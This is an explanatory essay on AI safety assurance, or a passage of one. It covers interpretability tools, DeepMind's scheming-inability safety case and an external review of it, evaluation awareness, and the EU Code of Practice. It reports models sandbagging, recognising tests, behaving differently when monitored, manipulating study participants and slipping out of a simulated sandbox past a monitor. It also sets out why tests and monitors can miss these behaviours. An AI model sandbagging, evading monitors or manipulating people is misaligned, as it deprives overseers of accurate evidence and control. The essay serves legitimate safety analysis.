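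A complete account had proved difficult, and partial answers had become more urgent. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch problems, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example and notes that OpenAI reported a similar change in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic also needs to know why its models have misbehaved, which often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Monitors based on these tools already run in production, but Lindsey does not think they are reliable enough to be a primary defence.

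Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring the results. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says he spent the first half of 2024 improving how well replacement networks reconstructed a model, and learned little from it. In another project, the method that worked was a simple one, subtracting the difference between the model's activations on two prompts.

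The best reason to want more than partial tools is that they are poor at showing that something is absent. One clear observation can establish that a model represents an idea, but to establish that it has no hidden goal, someone would have to account for every part of the model that could hold one. In an essay that predates the team's change of direction, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the related point that companies keep AI out of some high-stakes work because they cannot fully set limits on its behaviour, and that better interpretability could help them limit its possible errors. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) also argues that understanding mechanisms would help people monitor and control AI systems. Lindsey and Nanda, who led the two changes of direction, are among the paper's authors, so they evidently still saw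 value in the larger aim.

The teams may also have given up too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argues that individual neurons are far more readable than researchers had thought. Researchers turned to replacement networks largely because each neuron seemed to do several unrelated jobs. One famous neuron, in an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review.

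In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of the neurons in a language model interpretable. Cammarata calls the new view a working hypothesis, and the new percentages depend on how much weight a researcher gives a neuron's weaker responses.

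The same report mentions sceptics, including Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how top models work. The two percentages contradict each other less than they seem to, because knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't explain how the neurons work together.

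If Cammarata is right, researchers could study a model directly and avoid the errors that Ladner and Althoff measured in replacement networks. Cammarata's evidence gives reason to expect better explanations of large models, but not yet guarantees, because proofs would still be hard. The 2–4% of neurons that are unexplained and the weak responses of the others are the kind of remainder that ruined the bounds for a one-layer network.

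### Claims that rule out another explanation

Until a model can be fully explained, people have to choose a few claims about its mechanism to test. The most useful claims distinguish between two explanations of the same good behaviour. For example, a model that refuses a dangerous request during a safety test may refuse such requests generally, or it may have refused because it recognised the test. Repeating the test won't tell the auditor which explanation is right, because the model would refuse in either case.

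*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a tool that can help here. It uses two copies of the model under study, one trained to describe the model's internal activity in words and the other to reconstruct the activity from that description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test, but its output did not mention this. Good behaviour in those cases is weaker evidence of how the model would behave in ordinary use.

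Training rewards the descriptions for allowing an accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward them for being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods. Relying on a description that mentions no suspicion would be riskier, since the tool may have missed it.

An experiment on the model can give better evidence. An auditor who has found the activity that represents "this is a test" can suppress it and repeat the request. If the model now complies, its earlier refusal depended on recognising the test. If it still refuses, that explanation becomes less likely, assuming the suppression worked and the model has no other way to recognise the test. Gross and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a small scale by deleting the part of the attention calculation that depends on position. Accuracy did not fall, which showed without a proof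 that the network was not relying on the order of the numbers.

A certified circuit for the refusal would not by itself show that the model refuses for the right reason, because a circuit that detects tests could be just as faithful and just as small. An auditor should therefore choose a claim that would be false if the model were behaving well for the wrong reason.

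## A safety case for scheming: two capabilities stand in for a class of harms

A model may pass a safety test for the wrong reason, and nobody can yet examine a large model closely enough to rule that out. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented a safety case meant to hold whatever the model's reasons were. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm by scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that its developers did not intend, because it lacked abilities that harmful scheming requires.

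### Safety cases and claim trees

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Aerospace, offshore energy and other industries where failures can kill people later adopted it too.

The core of a safety case is its claim tree, in which smaller claims support a top claim. For a lift, the top claim might be that it is safe enough for a ten-storey office. An engineer could support this with one claim for each hazard, such as the car falling or moving with its doors open. A record of brake tests could then support the claim about falling. The list of hazards may come from an analysis such as STPA.

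Engineers commonly draw these trees in one of two notations. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), claims are "goals", a "strategy" explains how smaller goals support a larger one, and a "solution" points to evidence. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) has similar parts, which give it its name. Both notations have a place for the reasoning that connects a claim to its evidence. A brake test in March is evidence about a full lift in December only if someone can explain why the brakes will not have worn out by then. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI safety case for omitting this reasoning between its evidence and its claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack.

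### The tree for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Two terms in DeepMind's tree need explaining. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and how people are using and watching it, together with the ability to use that knowledge. In words, the tree looks like this:

- Top claim: in its stated deployment, the model could not cause severe harm even if it had goals that its developers did not intend.
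  - The "needs" branch: to cause severe harm, such a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
    - It would need that much stealth because ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm, and the model would face similar oversight.
    - It would need situational awareness because experts agree that it would.
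  - The "lacks" branch: the model lacks at least one of the two.
    - It lacks the stealth because it does worse than people on tasks that reflect the stealth needed for real scheming.
    - It lacks the awareness because it fails tasks that a model with basic awareness would pass.

Phuong and colleagues used five tests of stealth skills, such as concealing an action, avoiding an automatic monitor and steering a person towards a bad decision. In most of their 11 awareness tests, the model could finish the task only if it noticed a restriction in its own settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the most demanding concealment tests and generally failed the awareness tests. The comparison with people was less clear, because people did worse than the model on two of the five stealth tests. In the influence test, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without anyone noticing. Phuong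 and colleagues said readers should take the human results "with a pinch of salt" and called their own thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

### How one missing capability can cover unlisted harms

A house with no gas supply cannot have a gas explosion. An inspector who confirms that there is no supply does not need to list every appliance that might leak. DeepMind's argument works in the same way. Suppose that every harm *h* in a class *H* requires a capability *C*:

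$$\forall h\in H:\ h\text{ occurs}\Rightarrow\text{the model has }C.$$

If the model lacks *C*, no harm in *H* can occur, including harms that nobody has thought of. A list of properties does not rule out unforeseen harms. The ten properties of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, for example, covered only the situations that engineers had written down.

The argument can fail in two ways. A house without a gas supply can still explode if someone brings in a gas cylinder, and an inspector who finds no gas supply may have overlooked an old pipe. Similarly, scheming may not require the two capabilities, or the tests may miss a capability the model has.

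DeepMind's version names two capabilities and says that a schemer needs both, so lacking either one is enough. The chance that the argument fails is therefore limited by

$$P(\text{fails})\le P(\text{"needs" is false})+P(\text{the model has both}).$$

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that the "needs" claim is false, and that each set of tests has a 10% chance of having missed a real capability. If the two sets of tests fail independently, the chance that both are wrong is 1%, and the total chance of error is at most 6%. If the same flaw would spoil both sets, the total could be 15%. The second capability therefore adds much less assurance when the evidence about it comes from the same kind of test.

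Stealth also comes in degrees, so Phuong and colleagues had to choose a level *s* that satisfies

$$\text{the model's stealth}<s\le\text{the least stealth that severe harm requires}.$$

A higher *s* makes it easier to show that the model falls short, but harder to show that a schemer needs that much capability. At a very low *s*, the "needs" claim is almost true by definition, since scheming is covert, but a capable model would probably pass the tests. Phuong and colleagues set *s* at the level of the most skilled humans, so the harder part of their case is showing that scheming requires that much capability.

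### Searching for defeaters

In 2026 a team of six looked for flaws in the argument and described their review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). Each spent about one day a week on it for three months, with little contact with Google DeepMind. They thought the case was unusually explicit for a public argument in favour of releasing a model, which is partly why they could find so much to criticise.

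DeepMind's argument uses a method that Bloomfield and Rushby set out in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Arguments built this way use only five kinds of step, and their writers state the conditions under which each step is valid. One kind is substitution, which applies a conclusion about one thing to another. DeepMind's argument uses substitution to apply a conclusion about human employees to AI models. The condition is that models resemble people in every way that matters for oversight, and critics can challenge it because it is written down.

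Authors must also search systematically for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim or a step might fail. A defeater can contradict a claim, as a counterexample does, or show only that the evidence does not support it. The aim is to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Anyone who wants to go ahead despite remaining doubts has to estimate the risk and explain why it is acceptable.

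The reviewers listed 20 defeaters, and Phuong and colleagues had already named half of them. For example, both teams noted that a model may act faster than its overseers can, and that a company under commercial pressure may watch the model less closely than it watches employees. Phuong and colleagues nonetheless expected their case to hold in the near future. They did not estimate how much risk the unresolved defeaters left.

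**Does severe harm require that much stealth?** The "needs" branch depends on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot do severe harm. The diagram labels the evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short analogy with human employees. They offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

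DeepMind's case did not define severe financial harm, so the reviewers set a threshold of $1 billion. Knight's loss was below that, and CrowdStrike's was well above it. Both were accidents, so neither shows that a person could do as much damage on purpose. But they do show that a single harmful change can get past ordinary checks without skilled concealment. A deliberate change that looked like an honest mistake might need to pass only the same checks, so the most skilled humans are probably too high a bar.

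The evidence about situational awareness is also weaker than the label "expert consensus" suggests. The reviewers agree that the sources DeepMind cites show that awareness matters and comes in degrees, but they found nothing in them that establishes the minimum a schemer would need. One of the sources also describes alignment failures that require no awareness. And a model may not have to work out its situation if its users supply that information with the task.

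The reviewers judged that only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support to DeepMind's claim. A model could do badly on one of the others, a long strategic task, just because it was poor at planning. Nine of the 11 awareness tests shared one pattern, so the reviewers counted the 11 as about three distinct tests. Phuong and colleagues also tested the model mainly by itself, whereas a company would use it with tools, stored memories and other software that could add to its abilities.

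To weigh the results, the reviewers asked how much more likely they were if the claim was true than if it was false. As a ratio, this is

$$\frac{P(\text{model fails the tests}\mid\text{it lacks the ability})}{P(\text{model fails the tests}\mid\text{it has the ability})}.$$

Suppose a model without the ability would fail 95% of the time, and a model with it would fail 10% of the time. A failure is then 9.5 times as likely from a model without the ability, so it is fairly good evidence that the ability is missing. But a model that has the ability and deliberately hides it, which researchers call sandbagging, would also fail about 95% of the time. Since a failure is about as likely from a sandbagging model as from one without the ability, it is no evidence of which one is being tested. Phuong and colleagues acknowledged that a model might sandbag but had no way to rule it out.

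The reviewers gave no figures because they thought any would be too subjective. They concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably do these particular tasks, and weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use. They added that engineers often have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion for systems that can do severe harm. By the statistical rule used earlier for random prompts, showing this would take about three billion tests without a failure.

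These objections to DeepMind's case matter most if the company used it to decide whether to release a model. The reviewers could not tell whether it did, or whether the case was only a research exercise. The documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case.

### A robotics firm inherits the argument

Companies that buy an AI model would benefit from receiving a safety case with it, much as a carmaker relies on the safety documents for a component. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) examines whether DeepMind's safety case could serve this purpose. It uses the example of RobotCorp, a fictional company that makes robots that work alongside people and wants a Gemini 2.5 agent to write the robots' software.

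RobotCorp's top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm means a death, more than one casualty or a loss of over $10 million. The company splits the permitted risk equally between harm that involves human malice and harm that does not, then splits the non-malicious half equally between mistakes and scheming. This leaves a limit of 1 in 40,000 for scheming.

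The inherited argument could not support that limit. Its $1 billion threshold for severe harm is 100 times RobotCorp's, so a model could be incapable of "severe" harm and still be able to bankrupt a customer. DeepMind had also assumed that its own oversight would be in place, but that oversight does not come with the model. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the apparent inability argument was partly a control argument, which relies on safeguards to stop a misaligned model. The defeaters listed by the external review also remained unresolved.

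The team kept the inability argument as one leg of the case and added two others. One consists of physical limits on the robots that no software can override. The other is a set of checks on the agent's code, including several automatic tools and a review by two engineers who do not see the agent's own explanation at first. The team then listed 18 defeaters for the new case. They had replaced the assumption that one of them attacked, and the other 17 remained unresolved. The most serious were:

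| Part of the case | Defeater still open |
|---|---|
| Oversight | The agent may act too fast for people to respond |
| Oversight | Several checks may fail for the same reason |
| Inability | A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it |
| Inability | The stealth and awareness claims both rest on the same kind of test |
| Inability | Tools, memory and other software may add abilities that the tested model lacked |
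| Whole case | Working with the agent may change employees' behaviour in ways nobody can foresee |

More evidence could settle some of these, but not the last. The team also had no evidence yet that the new checks would work. They therefore stopped using the case to support deploying the agent and used it only to support a decision on whether to fund the controls and tests that a later deployment would need. They expect to drop the inability argument from future versions.

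A comparison with official British guidance on disloyal employees revealed further gaps in RobotCorp's case. The guidance describes malicious behaviour as a product of capability, opportunity and motivation, but the case contains little about motivation because it assumes that the agent is misaligned. The case also omits the possibility that the agent might influence employees. DeepMind's two capabilities could not have revealed that possibility, because a precondition argument does not require a list of the routes to harm.

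RobotCorp is imaginary, and four people worked on its case for 12 weeks, so the exercise cannot show how often real companies would face these problems. It is also not an independent check on the external review, since Barrett led that review and Bloomfield co-developed Assurance 2.0. But the mismatch in thresholds and the missing oversight follow from DeepMind's wording, so a real customer would face both.

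Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to supply component safety cases that state the conditions a customer must meet, as makers of railway equipment do. A true inability argument, with no assumptions about oversight, would be especially useful, but they doubt anyone will be able to write one for the most capable models much longer.

### How an inability claim expires

DeepMind limited its case to Gemini 2.5 Pro and its immediate successors, and to a period of about four months. An expiry date was sensible because the case relies on the model lacking certain abilities, many of which developers are trying to improve. An agent that understands its surroundings and plans well is more useful for ordinary work, and may also be better at scheming.

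Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, has grown quickly. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from showing almost none of it to near the level of American models in a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026), which covers the same research by the lab Neo Research, lists Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among these models. A claim that one of them could not recognise a test might have been true when its developer began a safety review and false by the next release.

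The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published similar evidence in December 2026. In one of the tests behind its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Models also sometimes behaved differently depending on whether they were being monitored, as a Chinese news report on the findings notes (凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

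AISI's results are also relevant to stealth. Researchers told models to try to leave a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, and the researchers had turned off its safeguards. The monitor caught almost all the attempts that needed the most complex actions.

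The full technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

These results do not prove that Mythos 5.2 has both of DeepMind's capabilities. Recognising a test is only one part of situational awareness, and AISI did not compare the model's stealth with that of the most skilled humans. The 96% figure also does not show that the model can tell tests from real use. It might suspect a test just as often during ordinary work, and someone would have to measure that to find out.

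Even so, the figure undermines any new inability case based on the same tests. If a model often suspects it is being tested, it may fail because it lacks the ability or because it held back. This flaw would affect the stealth and awareness tests together, as in the case from the earlier calculation where the second capability adds nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro may well have lacked both abilities in 2025, but a developer would need different evidence to make the same claim about a model from late 2026.

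### The Nimrod and the charge of confirmation bias

Safety cases have critics in the industries that invented them. Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, warns of confirmation bias. People who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and may overlook signs of danger. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Leveson recommends trying instead to show that the system is unsafe.

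The standard example of a failed safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod Review (2009), an official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that leaked fuel had most likely caught fire on a hot air duct. The safety case, which the manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up between 2001 and 2005, had missed this danger. Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork.

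The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases are bad for clear thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that these criticisms describe "paper safety", a document written at the end to approve a decision already made. In their view, a proper safety case begins with the design and keeps changing until the system is retired. The people who write it keep a record of hazards, reduce each risk where they can and name the person who accepts what is left. An aircraft engine, for example, is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests are only part of the evidence.

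Feakins and colleagues think many safety cases for advanced AI are closer to paper safety, because researchers write them after training and base the argument for safety on tests that found no dangerous ability. Researchers justify the use of safety cases by their record in other industries, but Feakins and colleagues argue that they lose this justification if they leave out the practices behind that record. The external reviewers make a similar complaint about DeepMind's case, which doesn't cover how the company controls changes to its models or protects its tests from tampering.

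The Nimrod partly supports this reply, since its safety case was written decades after the aircraft was designed. But defenders could dismiss any failed safety case as badly made, so they need evidence that well-made ones prevent accidents. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN, but this only shows that the method is widely used.

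A more direct way to counter confirmation bias is to assign someone to attack the case. DeepMind's external reviewers followed Leveson's advice and began by trying to show that the model was not safe to deploy. They also wrote three "counter-cases" to argue that the evidence does not justify the conclusion. In these they objected to the reliance on tests, the reliance on human oversight, and the lack of evidence about how the company works. Their review shows that outsiders can find serious gaps with only a published paper and about four months of work in total. But the Nimrod's safety case also had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, so having an outside reviewer does not guarantee that such gaps will be found.

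Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", so that authors would start from the dangers. Some AI researchers now suggest using both. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and they prefer a safety case that begins with a thorough search for hazards. Their example safety case for an AI model addresses two hazardous events at every stage from training to use: a model pretending to share its developers' goals, and a model helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. As with the Nimrod, the argument would not cover a danger left off the list.

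## The EU Code of Practice: risks and model properties listed in advance

AI developers who write a safety case choose which dangers it addresses, and may leave out an important one. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, removes part of that choice for developers of the most advanced models who sign its safety chapter. They must assess four named risks and search for others with the help of a long list of model properties.

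### Who wrote the Code and whom it concerns

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale risks from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Code describes one way to meet these duties.

Thirteen independent experts drew up the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Nine of them led the work on its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). They spent nine months on several drafts, taking comments from AI companies, civil society groups and other experts. They explain in a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*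 that they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. They also warn that hundreds of models could pass the training threshold within a few years, and urge the European Commission, the EU's executive, to keep the duties focused on the most advanced ones.

Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. A company that does not sign must show another way that it complies with the Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

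The Code states in its objectives that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a regulator could still find that a signatory had broken the law. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) suggest more legal protection than signatories get when they describe a "presumption of conformity" for companies that follow the Code.

The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The Commission's AI Office, which does this work, had 36 staff in its evaluation unit in July 2026 (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The Code's drafters had called for an AI safety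 unit of 100.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic have since received requests about AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption applies to such tests. The Code does cover development before release, but it is voluntary. In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

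### Four fixed risks and an open search

Every signatory must assess these four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN):** the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

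The signatory must then compile a list of other candidate risks from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, privacy, non-human welfare and the concentration of power. The signatory must take into account what it knows about the model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses, as well as relevant information from the AI Office.

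A candidate counts as systemic if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the businesses and products that use the model. If *L* is the list of candidates, the risks to assess are

$$\{\text{CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence, manipulation}\}\ \cup\ \{r\in L:\ r\text{ meets all three conditions}\}.$$

The company compiles *L* and applies the conditions itself. A risk can be left out because nobody thought of it or because the company decided that it failed a condition. The Code's examples include sexual images made without a person's consent, but a company could argue that this risk fails a condition because much weaker models can produce such images too. The company cannot remove any of the four fixed risks in this way.

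To help with the search, the Code also lists possible sources of risk:

| Kind of source | Number listed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities: what the model can do | 14 | Planning far ahead, evading human oversight, automating AI research |
| Propensities: what it tends to do | 10 | Inventing facts, resisting changes to its goals, colluding with other models |
| Affordances and other factors: its configuration and surroundings | 13 | Access to tools, level of human oversight, number of users |

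Most of these are too vague to verify. "Evading human oversight", for example, can be verified only when someone specifies a task, a monitor and a pass mark. The Code describes its list as non-exhaustive and, unlike DeepMind's safety case for scheming, does not claim that harm requires any particular capability. A developer therefore cannot rule out a risk just by showing that a model lacks a listed capability.

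For each risk it identifies, the company writes scenarios in which the harm could occur. It then models the routes to that harm, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". The number of scenarios and their level of detail need only be "appropriate", which leaves a lot of room for judgement.

### From harmful manipulation to an experiment

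The Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) shows what is needed to measure one of the four risks. It is a research paper, not a report to the AI Office, but its method can be compared with the Code's steps.

A scenario could start from several sources on the Code's list, such as a model's ability to manipulate people, its tendency to do so, and a very large number of users. For example, a company could secretly instruct its chatbot to turn users against a proposal in a referendum. Suppose 20 million voters discuss the proposal with it, and one in 200 changes their vote when a leaflet would not have persuaded them. That is 100,000 votes, enough to decide a close referendum. In an experiment with 1,000 people, the same effect would change only five votes, which would be hard to distinguish from chance.

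Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The topics came from public policy, finance and health. Each experiment followed the same general plan:

1. Participants rated their belief about a topic on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. Some of them discussed it with the model for at least five exchanges, while the model pursued a hidden goal of promoting one side. For one group, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. For another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.
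3. A comparison group read cards that also favoured one side.
4. Everyone rated their belief again. The researchers then asked them to commit to an action in principle, and to commit money.

Comparing the two sets of instructions helps separate what the model can do when told to manipulate from what it tends to do anyway. The model used manipulative tactics when told to, and it changed participants' beliefs and behaviour. The results varied between topics and countries. The frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well the model influenced people, so a developer that only counted manipulative messages could misjudge the danger.

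The experiment tests a definite claim, such as "people who talk to this model change their beliefs more than people who read the cards". But that claim differs greatly from the risk on the Code's list. The measure of influence includes honest persuasion as well as manipulation. The participants came from crowd-working websites, so the results may not apply to a finance minister. The stakes were low because deliberately harming participants would be unethical. Akbulut and colleagues treat small harms to individuals as a possible sign of large harms to society, which is reasonable but needs separate evidence.

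Under the Code, the developer has to make that connection. It must define measurable capability tiers for each of the four risks, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must then explain in a report to the AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that explanation. The developer's explanation is the coverage argument, which the Code itself does not supply.

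The Code is stricter about the tests themselves. Evaluators must try to draw out the model's full abilities and minimise the risk of sandbagging. They must have adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and the Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any.

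### What a fixed list gains

The main advantage of the four fixed risks is that a developer cannot exclude them. Otherwise, a company that found manipulation awkward to test might decide that it was not a systemic risk. *Regulating AI Agents* calls the four a mandatory floor. For any other risk, a company may replace the measurable tiers with different criteria if tiers do not suit that risk.

A shared list also makes companies easier to compare. The AI Office should receive an account of the same four risks from every signatory, with at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If one company tested for manipulation with thousands of people and another used a short questionnaire, the AI Office would see the difference. The results are harder to compare because each company defines its own tiers, so two companies could both report that a model was below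 their second tier and mean different things.

Some comparison was already possible without the AI Office's files. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published policies for managing such risks.

### What it costs

A fixed list can also draw attention away from risks that are not on it. Companies must always set tiers and run tests for the four listed risks, but another risk creates extra work only if the company decides it is systemic. A company that searches thoroughly for other risks may therefore create more work for itself than one that searches badly.

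Listing a property does not produce a good test for it either. In *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), Prandi, Suriani and colleagues used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks by the capabilities and propensities listed in the Code. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to invent facts, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or automating AI research.

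Other kinds of tests may still cover these abilities. Prandi and colleagues examined general question sets, but a multiple-choice question is a poor way to find out whether a model can evade a monitor, and developers use other tests for that. The study does show that a company could not satisfy the Code with the best-known benchmarks of 2025. Prandi and colleagues' version of the list also has 13 capabilities instead of 14. It omits the ability to cause serious and persistent violations of fundamental rights, so they did not check whether the benchmarks covered it.

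The drafters recommended reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years, so that companies could plan ahead, and making emergency changes only in very rare cases. Signatories must usually update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, so a new risk could go through several rounds of reports before it joined the fixed list. Until then, signatories would have to rely on the open search and guidance from the AI Office to identify it.

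The list of capabilities already included evaluation awareness, which became a much more pressing problem in 2026.

### Too narrow or too speculative?

According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, some participants in the drafting wanted the list to focus on extreme dangers to society, while others wanted equal attention to risks such as violations of fundamental rights. As a compromise, fundamental rights are one of the five broad types of risk, but they appear in the four fixed risks only to a limited extent, under manipulation. The company therefore decides during the open search whether discrimination and privacy risks qualify.

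The drafters only briefly explain why they chose these four. The Code refers to the types, nature and sources of systemic risk and to international approaches, but does not show how these lead to the list. A better clue is the accompanying statement, in which the drafters stress that the Act's definition centres on risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and mention difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. A hiring program can discriminate without being advanced, and other EU laws also apply to AI. These are good legal reasons to leave discrimination off the fixed list, but they do not show that its harm is smaller than that of the listed risks.

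The opposite objection is that some of the four risks, especially loss of control, are too speculative to be compulsory. There is no long accident record from which to estimate their probability, and companies might do more good by spending the money on harms that are already common. The Code answers with the precautionary principle, which it considers particularly important where the science does not yet permit a complete assessment. It also says signatories should consider where current trends in AI development could lead.

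This objection was stronger in 2025 than it is now. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders that describes 2026 attacks by AI systems on European computer systems as loss-of-control incidents. Such incidents do not show that people could lose control permanently, but they are a good reason to require an assessment. The complaint that the list is too narrow is harder to answer, because a real risk left off the list may get no testing at all, which is worse than the testing that may be wasted on a speculative one.

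### Has the open search found anything?

Each signatory must describe its search for further risks in its report to the AI Office. It can deliver the report by a public link or a secure channel, so outsiders may never see the details. The office's published priorities also contain little about the search. In a speech that Constantin quotes, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, mentioned questions about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Mätzler reports that companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions about their legal duties, which could include how they identify risks.

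None of this shows whether the search has led any company to add a fifth risk to its list. The open letter complains that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asks the EU to develop the capacity to verify those declarations.

The AI Office could learn a lot from the candidates that companies rejected. A reviewer could challenge those decisions if the report named each rejected candidate and the condition it failed. A report that listed only the four fixed risks, with no rejected candidates, would give the reviewer reason to doubt that the company had searched seriously. Some developers also publish their own lists, as Anthropic does in its risk reports, and outsiders can examine these directly.

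## Anthropic's risk reports: listed pathways and the harm outside them

Anthropic has published a list of pathways by which one of its Claude models could help cause a catastrophe. It has revised the list several times since October 2025, as its models have become more capable. It argues that if the risk on each listed pathway is low, the overall risk is low too.

### Nine pathways to sabotage

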